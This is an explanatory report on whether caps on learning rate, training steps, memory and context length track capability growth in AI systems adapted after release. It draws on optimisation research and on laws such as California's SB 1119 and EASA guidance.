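# Limits on learning rate, training updates and memory size as stand-ins for AI capability growth

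## What an input cap measures and what it stands for

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can keep changing after its developer releases it. The operator can train it on new data, let it keep notes between conversations, or improve the software around it. Any such change that alters the system's later behaviour is an adaptation. People who want to keep adaptation within safe bounds can use an input cap, which limits what goes into the change, such as the number of training steps or the size of the memory. They can also use an outcome test, which measures what the system can do after the change.

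A training step does no harm in itself, so a cap on training steps is useful only if the number of steps is a proxy, meaning a stand-in for something harder to measure. Here it stands in for capability growth, an increase in the range or difficulty of tasks a system can complete. The value of an input cap depends on how closely the input tracks capability and how much capability can grow while the input stays low.

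### An assistant under four rules

In an invented example, a software company runs an AI assistant for small accounting firms. The assistant answers questions about tax forms, drafts letters and reconciles clients' ledgers against their bank statements. It is built on a language model, a program that reads and writes text in word fragments called tokens. The company lets the assistant learn from its users under four rules.

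| Rule | Limit (illustrative) | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum learning rate | 0.00001 | How far one training step moves the model |
| Maximum training steps | 1,000 a month | How many such steps the company takes |
| Maximum memory store | 1 gigabyte | How much the assistant keeps between sessions |
| Maximum context window | 200,000 tokens | How much text the model takes in at once |

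The assistant can change in three places. One is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), from California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that during training the network receives an incomplete sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. When the prediction is wrong, training alters the strengths of the network's connections to reduce the error, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. The model's original developer did most of this training. Each month the accounting company fine-tunes the model, training it a little more on selected conversations from its own users. It may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs scored as good, such as a ledger that balances.

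Each adjustment of the weights is one gradient step. The company's computers take a batch of data and work out, for every weight, which direction of change would increase the error on that batch and how steeply. That set of slopes is the gradient. They then move the weights a little the opposite way. In the simplest version of the method:

new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate therefore scales the size of each change to the weights. The first rule limits the learning rate, and the second limits how often the company may update the weights. Both are meant to limit update volume, the amount of training in an adaptation, which one can measure in gradient steps, tokens or the distance between the starting and final weights.

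The assistant can also change through its memory store, which holds text, code or data that it writes down outside the weights and retrieves in later sessions. Suppose it works out that one client books rent quarterly and saves a note. The next month, the software finds the note and adds it to the model's input, without changing the weights. The note, the user's question and everything else in the input must fit inside the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take in at once. A gigabyte of plain English is roughly 250 million tokens, more than a thousand times the window in the table, so the software must choose what to retrieve.

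The remaining place where capability can grow is the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. None of the four rules covers it. If the company connects the assistant to a spreadsheet program, or has it check each ledger and try again when the totals disagree, users get better work from the same weights and notes.

Some of that improvement will be elicitation, which means bringing out an ability that the model already had but did not show. The distinction between elicitation and new learning hardly matters to the accountant, because either way the assistant can balance a ledger in April that it could not balance in March. It hardly matters for safety either, if the ability is dangerous. Capability growth therefore includes better use of what a system already has as well as new learning, although one could argue that nothing has grown in the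 first case.

### Inputs, loss and outcomes

Suppose someone wants to know in April how much the assistant changed in March. The company can read the inputs from its logs, for example 800 gradient steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 and 300 megabytes of new notes. It can also report the training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that an Nvidia A100 chip running at 312 trillion operations a second for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. Multiplying that figure by the number of chips gives the total.

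An outcome test takes more work. The company might give the assistant 200 ledgers with known answers and count how many it gets right. Pretraining loss falls between an input measure and an outcome test. It measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training (perplexity is the same measure on another scale). It is more informative about the result of training than a count of steps, but it doesn't measure how many tasks the model completes.

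These measures can disagree, and an input cap can fail in two ways. A false alarm occurs when the company exceeds the cap without any growth in ability. For example, if the company uses 1,500 steps to teach the assistant a new house style for letters, it breaks the second rule, but the assistant can do nothing it could not do before. A miss occurs when ability grows while the company stays within the cap. In May the company takes no gradient steps, but it changes the scaffold so that the assistant retries failed ledgers. The score on the 200 test ledgers rises from 90 to 150, although every quantity that the rules limit is the same as in April.

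Heim and Koessler describe the same pair of errors for training compute, where a low threshold may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. Choosing a better number can fix misses in which the input rose but stayed under the limit. But the company would still miss the May change even if it lowered its step limit to one a month.

### Ceilings and triggers

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether the number is a ceiling, which the company may not pass, or a trigger, which only adds duties such as testing. If the second rule is a ceiling, the company's training job stops at step 1,000, and the house-style job would be impossible. If it is a trigger, the company may continue once it has run the 200 ledgers and any other tests the rule prescribes, so the house-style job would only be delayed. A miss is equally bad in both cases, because nobody learns that anything has happened.

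Heim and Koessler defend training compute, the best-studied input, as a regulatory trigger. They want regulators to use it as an "initial filter" to select models for closer scrutiny, but generally not to determine which safeguards a developer ultimately needs. They call compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities" and consider it an even cruder proxy for large-scale harm. They would let regulators attach precautionary safeguards to a compute threshold, provided these can be lifted later if they prove unnecessary. A hard cap on an input needs a further argument, because a measure can be accurate enough for choosing which developers to test but too crude for ordering any of them to stop.

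### What makes a good proxy

This report judges each input by four criteria. An observer should know the quantity before the change is made and be able to check it easily. The quantity should be closely tied to ability, and it should be hard to keep low while ability grows.

These follow, with some trimming, the features for which Heim and Koessler recommend training compute. A developer can easily calculate compute, and can estimate it before training begins. Outsiders can check it too, since a company that rents out the chips can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing anything proprietary. Compute tracks ability because, under scaling laws, more training compute goes with lower loss, which tends to go with greater ability. They argue that it is also hard to game, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold will generally end up with a weaker model.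 More efficient algorithms do weaken the relation between compute and ability over time, but in their view gradually. They add that compute tracks cost, so a threshold spares small developers, though this advantage concerns who should bear the burden of regulation and has no bearing on whether compute measures ability.

The four criteria conflict with each other. Heim and Koessler accept that risk estimates and capability tests are better proxies for risk than compute is, but much harder to measure. For the accounting assistant, the learning rate does very well on the first criterion, since an engineer sets it before the job starts. It does less well on the second if the checker is an outsider, who would need access to the training code or its logs to confirm that the job used that value. The last two criteria are harder, and the arguments for compute on those criteria do not simply carry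 over to adaptation.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in pretraining, the large initial training run, and exclude fine-tuning. They point out that scaling laws describe performance as a function of pretraining compute, so there is no empirical basis for adding the rest. Fine-tuning usually takes around 1% as much compute as pretraining, and many different companies repeat it on the same model, which makes constant re-measurement impractical. This is reasonable for a rule about new models, but the same paper cites estimates that enhancements made after pretraining can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. If a small input can have an effect that large, a cap on the input has to be very tight to restrain capability growth, and a cap that tight would also stop much harmless maintenance.

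### Why anyone would cap adaptation

There is still a serious argument for input caps, which is that a reviewer can check the settings for a planned training job and refuse it before any weights change. An outcome test has to wait until the new version exists, and someone has to repeat it for each version. That is tolerable for a model that changes once a year, but for an assistant that updates every month or every night, the testing could easily cost more than the training. Heim and Koessler similarly insist that any first filter use a quantity that is easy to measure early, which in their view rules out capability tests as a first filter.

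Input caps also need no agreed definition of capability. A recent California statute shows how much work such a definition can involve. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026, as Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. It governs companion chatbots, AI systems able to meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must carry out a risk assessment before it offers a new or substantially modified chatbot. A substantial modification is an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". This trigger depends on results, so somebody has to judge which changes are material. The operator must then describe its evaluation methods, cite the public benchmarks it consulted, and justify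 relying on those alone if it did so. The statute also limits a child, by default, to two hours of chatting a day. This restricts use rather than changes to the chatbot, but applying it only requires measuring time.

For people worried about unforeseen dangers, the strongest argument for an input cap is that it can limit abilities nobody thought to test. Testing the assistant on the 200 ledgers does not show whether it has become better at talking clients into bad investments or finding flaws in banking software. A cap on training steps can hold back such abilities without anyone having to list them, though it also holds back wanted learning. It protects only to the extent that limiting steps limits ability, and it does not cover abilities that come from the scaffold.

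### Caps in existing rules

The closest legal counterparts to the four rules concern memory. Adam's Law requires operators, from 1 July 2027, to switch off "persistent conversational memory" for users under 18 unless a parent turns it on. The term covers a chatbot's use of earlier conversations in later ones, with exceptions for such things as safety information and user preferences. For users aged 16 and 17, an operator may provide memory by default if it installs controls that keep its child-safety measures from degrading, such as "limits on multiturn conversations". Such a limit resembles a cap on context length, since a longer conversation takes up more of the window, but the statute gives no figure. A draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2026 would have required operators, by default, to delete a child's conversations within 48 hours,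 but the enacted default settings include no such deadline.

The U.S. Senate's *Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a bill Senator Markey introduced in March, would limit a chatbot's memory of minors by the age of the data. The chatbot could use a minor's personal data only if it had collected the data in the current session and within a "maximum permitted period of use" that the Federal Trade Commission would set. Using even one old sentence would break the rule, but an operator could comply with a very large store of recent data. The bill's findings cite privacy, emotional dependence and the tendency of long conversations to weaken a chatbot's safeguards, and its sponsors were not trying to limit capability.

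Aviation has something closer to a cap on training steps, set at zero. In March 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued guidance for machine learning in safety-related uses that covers only models "frozen" at the time of approval, not those that keep learning in service. Freezing is useful because the tests that supported approval still apply to the weights in use. But the restriction only defines what the guidance covers and does not prohibit anything. A proposed third issue of the guidance, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August, adds reinforcement learning, though a developer can complete that kind of training before approval too. At a September conference, EASA (2026) suggested questions to other aviation authorities about systems already in operation, and these concern outcomes, such as how an operator detects degraded performance or unexpected behaviour.

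None of these texts sets a numerical limit on learning rate, gradient steps, gigabytes of memory or tokens of context. A company could apply such limits to its products in an internal policy that outsiders never see. The four rules on the accounting assistant are best treated as hypothetical. The closest real equivalent is a threshold on training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

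## Learning rate

The accounting company's first rule caps the learning rate at 0.00001. How much that number restrains depends on the rest of the training set-up.

### What the cap bounds

In plain gradient descent, the simplest training method, each step changes a weight by the learning rate times the weight's gradient. *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) averages this gradient over the batch. A gradient of 2 means that the error would rise by two units for every unit added to the weight. At a learning rate of 0.00001, a gradient of 2 lowers the weight by 0.00002, and a gradient of 200 lowers it by 0.002. A cap on the learning rate therefore limits the ratio of movement to gradient, but it limits the movement itself only if something else limits the gradient.

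Most developers train language models with Adam or one of its relatives. An optimiser is the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014) introduced in *Adam*, keeps two running averages for every weight. One is the average of recent gradients and the other is the average of their squares. Leaving out some small corrections, the step is:

change in weight = −learning rate × (average gradient ÷ square root of average squared gradient)

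If every gradient becomes ten times larger, the top of the fraction grows tenfold. The average squared gradient grows a hundredfold, so its square root also grows tenfold and the two cancel. Whatever the gradient's size, a weight moves by about the learning rate at each step if its gradient keeps pointing the same way, and by less if the gradient keeps changing sign. Kingma and Ba give one exception. At their default settings, a weight can move by about 3.2 times the learning rate when its gradient is nonzero for the first time.

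Under Adam, a cap on the learning rate roughly limits how far each weight can move in a given number of steps. In 1,000 steps at a rate of 0.00001, a weight can move at most about 0.01. Halving the rate and doubling the steps gives the same limit, so capping the rate achieves little without also capping the number of steps. Most weights will move much less, because successive steps partly cancel. If each step went up or down at random, the typical distance after 1,000 steps would be about 0.0003.

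*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Japanese model whose 8 billion weights started at random values with a standard deviation of 0.02. A movement of 0.01 would be half of that, which is not negligible. The bound also doesn't depend on the direction of movement, so a thousand steps on polite letters have the same limit as a thousand on fraudulent ones.

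### Same number, different training

Suppose the company multiplies its loss, the error score that training reduces, by 100. The best possible weights stay the same, but every gradient becomes 100 times larger. Under plain gradient descent, a learning rate of 0.00001 then produces the same steps as a rate of 0.001 did before. Goyal and colleagues point out that this equivalence fails when the software also applies weight decay, a common addition that shrinks each weight slightly at every step, because the multiplier does not affect the shrinkage. Under Adam, the multiplier cancels out, so the company gains nothing. A rule that limits the learning rate without specifying the optimiser therefore leaves room for this workaround.

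Low-rank adapters offer a route that does work under Adam. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. Instead of changing them, the company can freeze the matrix, W, and train two thin matrices beside it: B, with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A, with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Together these hold about 131,000 numbers. The model then computes with:

W + (α ÷ r) × B × A

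Here r is the rank, 16 in this case, and α, which the engineer chooses, scales the product of A and B. The learning rate controls how fast A and B themselves change.

*LoRA Without Regret*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, works out the consequence. The method is usually called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Suppose the engineer cuts the learning rate tenfold, starts A at a tenth of its usual size and raises α a hundredfold. B starts at zero and now grows in steps a tenth as large, so the product of B and A is a hundredth of what it was. The larger α makes up the difference. Under Adam, training then proceeds exactly as before, apart from the effect of a tiny stabilising constant. An adapter recipe that breaks the learning-rate rule at 0.0001 would comply at 0.00001 and produce the same model.

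Raising α can work better than raising the learning rate. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports fine-tuning runs on a model with about a billion weights, starting from a rate of 0.00002 and an α of 16. Increasing α alone reached a lower loss than increasing the rate alone. Across four combinations of model and data, the best α at such rates was 256 or more. The paper's explanation is that the useful part of each update grows with α times the rate, while an unhelpful by-product grows with α times the square of the rate.

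Adapters can undermine a learning rate cap even when nobody is trying to evade it. In sweeps over 14 models, Thinking Machines found that the best rate for adapters was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Its *LoRA Primer* warns that people often keep their old rate when they switch to adapters, and wrongly conclude that adapters work poorly. A cap that suits full fine-tuning would hold adapters well below their best rate, while one that suits adapters would let full fine-tuning run at about ten times its best rate.

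The best learning rate also differs between types of adapter. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on mathematics with plain adapters and nine variants. The best accuracies of all ten were within 0.84% of each other, but one variant, which differs from the plain method in how it chooses the starting values of A and B, needed a rate about ten times lower. The best rate can also depend on rank. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) reports that it falls as the rank rises if a fixed multiplier replaces α ÷ r. With α ÷ r, Thinking Machines found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512.

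Many networks normalise a layer's results, or rescale them to a standard size. Doubling all the weights in such a layer doubles its results, but the rescaling removes the difference, so only the direction of the weights matters. Moving the weights a given distance changes their direction more when they are small. Under Adam, the relevant quantity is therefore the effective learning rate, which is the learning rate divided by the overall size of the weights.

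Language models do not have this property exactly, since parts of them still depend on the size of the weights. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how far it holds in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained a model of 124 million weights with four learning rate schedules: a standard one, one that rose steadily, one that fell steadily and one that oscillated. At every step they adjusted the size of the weights so that the effective rate was the same in all four runs. The loss curves differed from the standard run by 0.0018 to 0.0026 on average, while changing only the random starting weights made a difference of about 0.011. In 26 such comparisons, on models of up to a billion weights, the average gap stayed below 0.005. The match was looser when they removed one kind of normalisation or made the rate oscillate quickly. The experiments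 measured only loss in pretraining, so they don't show what happens to abilities in fine-tuning, but they make it hard to treat the nominal rate as what drives learning.

The effect of a learning rate also depends on batch size. Goyal and colleagues compare taking k small steps, each on its own batch, with taking one step on the combined batches at k times the rate. The small steps move the model by the rate times the sum of the k average gradients. The average gradient over the combined batch is that sum divided by k, so one step at k times the rate produces the same movement, provided the gradients hardly change during the small steps. Under the resulting linear scaling rule, the learning rate increases in proportion to the batch size. With this rule and a gradual warm-up at the start, they trained an image classifier on batches of up to 8,192 images, instead of the usual 256, with no loss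 of accuracy.

A company could apply the rule in reverse to get under the cap. If it uses plain gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.00004 with 128 examples per batch, it could switch to 0.00001 with 32. It would then need four times as many steps to process the same data, which might put it over the step limit.

For Adam, most published derivations instead give a square-root rule, so a learning rate four times lower goes with a batch sixteen times smaller. For Muon, a newer optimiser, there may be no general conversion. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) tested 216 candidate rules on a language model and 648 on an image classifier, in set-ups that combine Muon with a version of Adam. The best rule for the image classifier scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, while the best rule for the language model kept the learning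 rate fixed and changed the weight decay.

### A change of optimiser

Muon processes the gradient of a whole weight matrix together and evens out its strength across directions. Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, compared it with AdamW, the common version of Adam with weight decay. They used reinforcement learning to teach small language models household tasks in a simulated environment. Under one training objective, AdamW did best at a learning rate of 0.000001, but at 0.00001 the model stopped succeeding at the tasks. At 0.00001, Muon ended with a success rate about 0.10 higher than AdamW at its best setting, and at 0.00003 about 0.11 higher. The limit in the accounting company's rule would therefore have allowed the AdamW run that failed and forbidden the Muon run at 0.00003.

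The nominal learning rates were also a poor measure of how far the weights moved. Muon's higher rate was 30 times AdamW's reference rate, but its typical update to the main weight matrices was only 3.53 times as large. When Ruan and colleagues matched the size of the updates, Muon's advantage in final success disappeared, so step size did matter in this experiment.

Naming Muon in the rule would not be enough either, because its versions scale the learning rate differently. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) describes a version that multiplies the rate by 0.2 times the square root of the matrix's longer side, so that engineers can reuse a rate chosen for Adam. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the factor is 12.8, so a rate of 0.00001 in that version has the same effect as 0.000128 in the version that Ruan and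 colleagues used.

### Falling rates and rising scores

A lower learning rate does not always mean less learning. With everything else unchanged, a very low rate slows learning over a fixed number of steps. But developers normally finish training by lowering the rate, often to zero, and test scores frequently climb fastest during this phase.

Liu, Kawahara and colleagues raised the learning rate of the 8-billion-weight LLM-jp-4 model to 0.0003 over 2,000 steps and then held it there. At three points in the first phase of pretraining, they copied the model and lowered the copy's rate to zero over its last 100,000 steps. This gave them a finished version while the main run could continue unchanged. Each time, the copy's scores rose rapidly once the rate began to fall. Scores again rose sharply at the end of the second phase, after about 10 trillion tokens, especially on tests of school mathematics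 and multi-step reasoning.

Other work helps separate the effect of the falling rate from that of other changes. Developers often switch to better data as they lower the rate. The *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) report on a Tamil language model acknowledges that the rate fell as new data and longer documents were introduced, so the drop in loss has no single explanation. The three LLM-jp-4 copies are cleaner evidence, because the team used one data mixture throughout the first phase. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that generate text by a different method, compares runs with and without the final reduction and finds that it improves loss by a steady 2.45%. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026), runs that stopped lowering the rate before it reached zero ended with consistently higher loss. The paper suggests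 that at a higher rate, updates remain too large for the model to settle into a good minimum.

The final phase builds on millions of steps at a high rate, so its gains are not evidence that a low rate would have taught these models everything from the start. But the final phase complicates a cap on the learning rate during adaptation, because a company could start from a model that had not been through that phase, and much of the remaining gain might come as the rate falls.

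That gain is also possible with a smaller cut in the rate, or none. *Seesaw* (Meterez, Morwani and colleagues, 2025) replaces each halving of the rate with a cut to about 71% of its value and a doubling of the batch size. On models of up to 600 million weights, this matched a standard falling schedule for the same computation and took about 36% less time.

*WSM* (Tian, Wang et al., 2025) keeps the learning rate constant and averages saved copies of the model. Suppose a model makes three equal-sized updates and is saved after each. The average of the three copies contains all of the first update, two-thirds of the second and one-third of the third, as if the rate had fallen along the way. The match is approximate, because a lower rate would have changed the later gradients. The researchers trained two branches from the same model, one with a falling rate and one with a constant rate, each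 on 400 billion further tokens. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, against 62.67 for the best model from the falling schedule. Averaging takes no gradient steps and has no learning rate, so if the accounting company averaged its last few monthly versions, none of its four rules would apply.

### An optimiser that changes during the run

All of these conversions assume that the update rule was fixed before training. *Reactive Optimizers* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption by putting an AI agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, in charge of a training run. The agent monitors the training and rewrites the optimiser's source code during the run, and it can give each group of weights a separate update rule.

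One test measured how many bits a small language model trained on Amharic needed to encode a sentence of unseen text, where fewer is better. The standard recipe reached 83.48 bits, and the agent, starting from the same recipe, reached 81.11. A search over learning rates found a fixed recipe that reached 80.89, which the agent improved only slightly, to 80.73. A better-chosen learning rate could therefore have provided most of the gain, but the agent came close to the search's result in a single run. The agent also beat the official recipes for two image generators.

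The company's first rule is hard to apply because the agent may write code with several learning rates, or none. It could hold a variable called "learning rate" at 0.00001 and multiply the update by 50 on the next line, without intending to evade a limit. A reviewer could no longer approve the recipe beforehand, because most of it would not exist yet. The company could instead compare the weights before and after each step and shrink any change that was too large. That would work with any optimiser, but it would limit weight change rather than the learning rate, and in normalised layers it would have to account for the size of the weights.

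### Damage, forgetting and the cooperative operator

A more modest use of a learning-rate cap is to stop a training job from wrecking a working model. Near the bottom of a valley in the loss, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the distance from the bottom by one minus the product of the learning rate and the curvature, which measures how steeply the sides rise. If the rate exceeds two divided by the curvature, every step lands further away than the last, and training diverges. If an engineer types 0.01 instead of 0.00001, a cap catches the mistake before the job starts and adds almost no overhead.

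The household-task experiments support this, and they also show that a safe limit has to be specific to the training setup. When Ruan and colleagues used another of their training objectives, the model trained with AdamW lost nearly all its success on the tasks at learning rates of 0.000005 and above. The accounting company's cap is twice that. The company would have to find the rate at which performance collapses for its own model, data and optimiser, and find it again whenever any of them changed.

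Damage can also build up when the learning rate is constant. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) proposes that normalised layers and weight decay can together cause sudden jumps in loss. In its experiments at a fixed rate of 0.03, weight decay shrank the weights of normalised layers much more than those of the final layer. Smaller weights in normalised layers raise the effective learning rate, even though the nominal rate stays the same. The risk is slight for the accounting company, because a thousand steps at a rate of 0.00001, with a typical weight decay of 0.1, would shrink the weights by about 0.1%. The risk is greater in a long training run at a high rate.

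Forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities while it learns new ones, is a less clear case. A lower rate limits how much any one step can overwrite, which matters for safety if the model might forget its training to refuse dangerous requests. But the company trains every month, so after a year of 1,000-step jobs the bound on each weight's total change has grown from 0.01 to 0.12, and the learning-rate rule does not stop it growing further. Changing the optimiser can matter too. Ruan and colleagues cite two fine-tuning studies in which switching from Adam to Muon worsened the trade-off between learning and forgetting at badly chosen rates.

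Collapse and forgetting are losses of ability, so preventing them with a learning rate cap is different from restraining capability growth. A cap can restrain growth only by limiting how far the weights can move, and only if large gains in ability require large movements.

A cooperative company can still make the learning rate meaningful by tying it to a fixed recipe. The rule would name the optimiser and its version, the batch size, the scaling of the loss, the weight decay and, for adapters, the rank, α and starting values. A change to any of these would require a new limit. Within such a recipe, a lower rate more tightly limits how far one training job can move the model. An auditor with access to the training code can check this, but a reported rate of 0.00001 is not enough on its own to tell whether an update is cautious or aggressive.

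## Training steps, data and the amount of weight change

The accounting company's second rule limits training to 1,000 gradient steps a month. The company could instead have limited the amount of training data or how much the weights change, and these measures often give different results.

### Three ways to count an update

A count of gradient steps doesn't measure how much data each step uses, which could be one conversation or a million. Counting training tokens avoids that problem, but whoever writes the rule has to decide whether text used ten times counts once or ten times. In reinforcement learning, the model generates most of its own training text, so a short list of problems can turn into billions of tokens.

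The change in a model's weights between the start and end of training can be measured by distance, rank or the share of weights altered. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in every weight. Rank is the number of linearly independent rows in the change to a weight matrix, so if every row of the change is a multiple of one row, the rank is 1. The share of weights altered is the fraction whose stored value differs after training.

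Suppose the company runs two jobs on a toy model with a single 4×4 weight matrix. Every conversation is 500 tokens long. Job A takes 1,000 steps on the same conversation and raises each of the 16 weights by 0.01. Job B takes 100 steps, each on 64 new conversations, and raises only the four diagonal weights, by 0.02 each.

| Measure | Job A | Job B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient steps | 1,000 | 100 |
| Tokens, counting repeats | 500,000 | 3,200,000 |
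| Distinct tokens | 500 | 3,200,000 |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Rank of the change | 1 | 4 |
| Share of weights altered | 100% | 25% |

Job A took more steps and changed a larger share of the weights, while Job B used more tokens and made a higher-rank update. Both moved the weights the same distance. The table doesn't show which job taught the model more.

### Large gains from a thousand examples

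In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and kept 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented. A Google Gemini model wrote out its reasoning on each. The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, to imitate that reasoning, which took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME24, a 2024 American mathematics contest, rose from 26.7% (8 problems) to 50.0% (15 problems). It reached 56.7% when the software added the word "Wait" each time the model would have stopped reasoning, a change that required no further training.

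With 32 examples in a batch, one pass over 1,000 examples takes about 31 steps, so the accounting company's limit would allow about 32 passes. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of 7, and the resulting model solved one more problem, though with only 30 problems the comparison is very noisy. The choice of examples mattered more than the number. A model trained on a random 1,000 from the pool solved 36.7% of the problems, and one trained on 1,000 chosen only for variety solved 26.7%, the same as with no training.

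Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems chosen from tens of millions, with worked solutions from human experts and strong models. Its AIME24 score rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its average over ten tests rose from 49.9% to 72.8%. (The starting AIME24 score differs from the one in *s1*, probably because the two teams ran the test differently.) Fine-tuning the model instead on 100,000 problems from a public collection lowered the average from 49.9% to 32.3%.

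Ye and colleagues also held the number of examples fixed. They trained models on solutions to the same 500 problems at five quality levels, and the model trained on the best solutions scored about 15 percentage points higher on AIME24 than the one trained on the worst. Replacing easy problems with contest problems, again 500 of each, made a difference of 16 points. A cap on the number of examples would not distinguish between any of these training runs.

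### One problem, or thirteen numbers

Reinforcement learning can work with even less data. *LIMR* (2025) found that training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on the full set of 8,523. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on a single problem. In each round, the model attempted the problem 1,024 times, and training reinforced the attempts that reached the listed answer. The best-known problem used in the paper asks for the wind speed that produces a given pressure on a sail. The most effective problem raised the model's score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same result as training on 1,209 problems.

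Training on this single problem used about as little data as possible, but it took many steps. Each round contained eight gradient updates, and the best runs took nearly 2,000 rounds, or about 15,000 updates, which is fifteen times the accounting company's monthly limit. Training on other single problems worked much faster. One number theory problem brought the score to 65.6% after 80 rounds, or 640 updates, which is within the limit.

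Much of the gain came from learning to give a final answer in the expected form, which the untrained model often failed to do, rather than from learning mathematics. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward and kept only a term that encourages varied output, the score still rose to 63.4%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, from a different family of models, improved only from 40.8% to 45.8% with the sail problem, though that was more than it gained from all 1,209 problems. A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem combining several subjects improved results more.

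The number of trainable values can shrink just as far. A low-rank adapter of the smallest ordinary size has about 2.5 million of them on a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026). Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced this to 13 with a method they call TinyLoRA. The model computes with:

W + U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v₁₃P₁₃) × Vᵀ

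W is a frozen weight matrix. U, Σ and V come from a standard decomposition that picks out the directions in which W acts most strongly. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix that gives one way of recombining those directions. Training sets only the thirteen v values, which determine how much of each recombination to add. Every adapted matrix in the model shares these values. Each value takes up two bytes, so the whole update takes up 26 bytes.

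Training these 13 numbers with reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems raised the model's average score over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training 196 numbers gave 53.2%, and training all 7.6 billion weights gave 55.2%. The scores for no training and for full training come from another team's paper, so differences in testing may explain some of the gaps. The paper's headline result is 91% on the school word problems of GSM8K, but it gives the untrained score as 76% in one place and 88.2% in another, so the gain is either about 15 points or less than 4.

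Imitation needed much larger updates than reinforcement learning. In the GSM8K experiments that started from 76%, training 13 numbers raised the score to 83% with imitation of worked solutions and to 91% with reinforcement learning. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution has to learn every word of it, relevant or not, whereas a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt. The newer Qwen3-8B reached 94.7% with 13 trained numbers. Larger models needed fewer trained numbers to get close to their best score, and Llama models needed roughly ten times as many as Qwen models. All of these experiments concern mathematics.

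### The share of weights that change

Full reinforcement learning can change every weight in a model, but it seems to leave most of them unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after this stage and found that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were the same. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, kept 86% of its weights after more than 8,000 steps. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on worked examples, left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

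Reinforcement learning may look like the gentler method to an auditor who measures the share of weights altered, but the rank of the same changes was over 99% of the maximum possible. The share also depends on how the computer stores numbers. Most developers use a 16-bit format, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that this format rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. At the company's maximum learning rate, roughly eight steps in the same direction would have to accumulate in a more precise copy before the stored weight changed. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that most of the weights that seem unchanged turn out to have changed when stored at higher precision. A company could therefore reduce the share it reports by storing the model in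 a coarser format.

### Large updates with small gains

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours measuring how reinforcement learning pays off as it continues. Their results fit a curve that flattens out:

gain so far = full gain ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

C is the compute spent, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been achieved, and B sets the steepness of the curve. B was about 2 for the main recipe, so 94% of the gain has been achieved at four times C_mid and 98% at eight times. A developer who doubles a long training run may therefore gain almost nothing. The longest run used 100,000 chip-hours and 7,400 steps on a model with 8 billion weights, and a curve fitted to its first half closely predicted the second half.

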